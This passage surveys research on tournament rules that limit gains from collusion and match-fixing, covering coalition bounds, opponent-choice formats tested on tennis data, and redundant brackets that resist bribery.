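In *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, Ding, Li and Wang (2026) proved that another rule, *Randomized Death Match*, also limits relative gains. It repeatedly picks two surviving players at random and eliminates the loser of their match. No pair can raise its joint chance of winning to more than 3/2 times the honest figure. In the same graph, r and s can reach this limit by raising their joint chance from 2/9 to 1/3. The cycle of A, B and C shows that no rule can do better if an unbeaten player must win. The drawback is an uneven workload,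 because a champion may play only once or in every match of the tournament.

These limits assume that colluding teams care only about their joint chance of winning, but a real team may also care about its own. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (2024) conjectures that some monotonic rule always picks an unbeaten team as the winner and never lets a pair's joint chance rise by more than the losing team's own chance falls. Ding and colleagues came close with a rule that limits the joint gain to twice the losing team's sacrifice. The best earlier limit was 11 times.

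Few organisers would want to use this rule. Suppose a very large field is evenly matched except for one team, which has beaten everyone but a single opponent. The rule gives that team about a 13% chance of the title and the opponent about 29%, and spreads the other 58% equally over the whole field.

### Larger groups and uncertain results

Larger coalitions can gain more. If 2k − 1 players are arranged in a circle and each beats the next k − 1, any player can become unbeaten with the help of the k − 1 players who beat them. By the same averaging argument, some coalition of k players can gain at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which is 2/5 for coalitions of three and approaches 1/2 as k grows.

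Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule would achieve these limits. Schvartzman and colleagues disproved this by showing that with 1,878 players, no rule that always picks an unbeaten player as the winner can limit every coalition of up to 939 players to a gain of 1/2. They also found a rule that limits every coalition's gain to 2/3, but it isn't monotonic, so a player acting alone may benefit from losing a match.

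*Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* (2023) shows that, under that rule, three teams that fix the matches among themselves can raise the probability that one of them wins by at most 31/60. Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup (2024), in *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three*, reduced this limit to 1/2 with a rule that gives most of the probability of winning to a few significant teams whenever some team is close to unbeaten. It is not known whether any rule can reach 2/5.

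All of these figures describe the worst case, in which the colluding players know every result in advance. Uncertainty makes collusion less rewarding. If match results are independent and nobody wins any match with a probability above 1/2 + ε, Ding and Weinberg proved that the best possible limit on a pair's gain is

ε/3 + 2ε²/3.

Two teams can sometimes raise the chance that one of them wins a tournament by fixing the match between them. "Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting" shows that the random bracket and Randomized Death Match both keep this gain as low as possible for a rule that always chooses an undefeated team when there is one. If the stronger team never has more than a 60% chance of winning a match, a pair can gain at most four percentage points. The limit rises to 12.5 points at 75%, and to about 33 points when match results are certain.

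Schneider and colleagues expect that organisers will still need heavy punishments, because even a few points can be tempting when a gold medal can make a career. They add that no tournament design can stop players from fixing matches for gambling profits.

### Letting players choose their opponents

In a group stage, a team that has already qualified may lose on purpose to get an easier place in the bracket. Guyon's *Choose your opponent* (2022) proposes letting the teams that did best in the group stage choose their opponents in the knockout rounds. A higher finish then usually gives a team a better choice, so it has little reason to lose on purpose. The organiser also loses control over the pairings. Guyon suggests that teams could make their choices on live television, and uses football's Champions League as an example.

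*Opponent choice in tournaments* (Hall and Liu, 2024) estimates the effects of letting players choose their opponents, using data from 2,215 men's professional tennis tournaments between 1991 and 2017. It uses 6,195 matches between players seeded 1 to 16 to estimate how often each seed beats each other seed. It then calculates each seed's chance of winning the title, assuming that players know these probabilities and choose as well as possible. The calculation covers two versions, one that keeps the original ranking throughout and one in which a player who beats a higher-ranked opponent takes over that opponent's rank.

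| Starting from | Seed | Ordinary bracket | Choice, original ranking | Choice, inherited ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last 8 | 1 | 31.2% | 34.4% | 33.9% |
| Last 8 | 4 | 11.5% | 8.1% | 9.8% |
| Last 8 | 5 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Last 16 | 1 | 30.7% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Last 16 | 14 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The top seed gains about three points, mostly at the expense of lower-ranked players. In the last 16, the top seed does best by choosing to play the 14th seed, who loses half of an already tiny chance under the original ranking. With four players left, the top seed would choose the fourth seed, the same opponent as in an ordinary bracket.

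The test is a calculation, and no tournament was played under the new rules. It also averages over everyone who ever held a given seed, which hides how well a player does against particular opponents, a main reason to choose one opponent over another. In Hall and Liu's example, Rafael Nadal won 71% of his matches against Andy Murray but only 65% against Juan Martín del Potro, a generally weaker player than Murray. The real gains for a top player could therefore be larger than those in the table.

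Choosing an opponent well is difficult because the top player now has to find a favourable bracket, as the organiser did before. A player who fears a particular rival should leave that rival to whoever is most likely to beat them, even if that means facing a stronger opponent. Hall and Liu's method takes up to an hour on a personal computer for 16 players. A highly ranked team could also use its choice to remove an ally's most dangerous opponent, so the format may create new opportunities for collusion in the knockout rounds.

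An Austrian ice hockey league, the Southern Professional Hockey League in the United States and the PRO Chess League already let some teams choose their opponents. Larger competitions may be slower to follow. The 2024 review *Tournament design* suggests that tradition and the nature of a sport may influence organisers more than a format's theoretical properties. Hall and Liu observe that organisers who want more money usually add teams rather than change the tournament's structure.

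### Extra matches as protection against bribes

*Tournament Robustness via Redundancy* studies how an honest organiser can design a tournament when she expects somebody to fix matches. It assumes that one player can beat all the others, but the organiser doesn't know who it is. A briber may reverse up to k results on every path from a leaf to the final. The organiser wants a tree in which the strongest player still wins, wherever she places the players.

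Her solution is to build a larger tree and put each player on several leaves. The design comes from methods for sending messages over an unreliable line. Starting from the final, the route down to the champion's leaf is a series of left and right turns, which one can write as 0s and 1s. A fixed match flips one digit. In the code behind the tree, two 1s in a row mean "delete the last three digits", so the sender can correct an error. The names of the leaves must then avoid consecutive 1s, which makes them longer, and every correction adds three rounds. The resulting tree has at most

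⌈1.44 log₂ n⌉ + 3k

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. As k grows, the tree can withstand fixed matches on almost a third of every path, while its size grows only as a power of the number of players.

That growth is still enormous for a real competition. With 16 players and one fixed result per path, the tree has up to nine rounds and 511 matches, instead of four and 15. Some of the 511 pair a player with themselves and don't have to be played. Withstanding four fixed results per path could require 18 rounds and more than 260,000 matches.

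In a 16-player tournament, playing every match as a best of three takes at most 45 games and protects against a briber who can fix one game per path. The redundant tree has an advantage only when the briber can fix a large share of the games. In a best-of series, a briber can eliminate the strongest player by fixing a majority of the games in a single match, and those games make up a smaller share of the path as the number of players grows.

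The guarantee also requires a player who beats everyone. Such a player wins any bracket played honestly, so the extra matches protect only against rigged results. When the results form a cycle, a tree with a number of rounds proportional to k × log₂ n can still protect the rightful winner of an ordinary bracket. Nobody yet knows whether rounds proportional to log₂ n + k would be enough.
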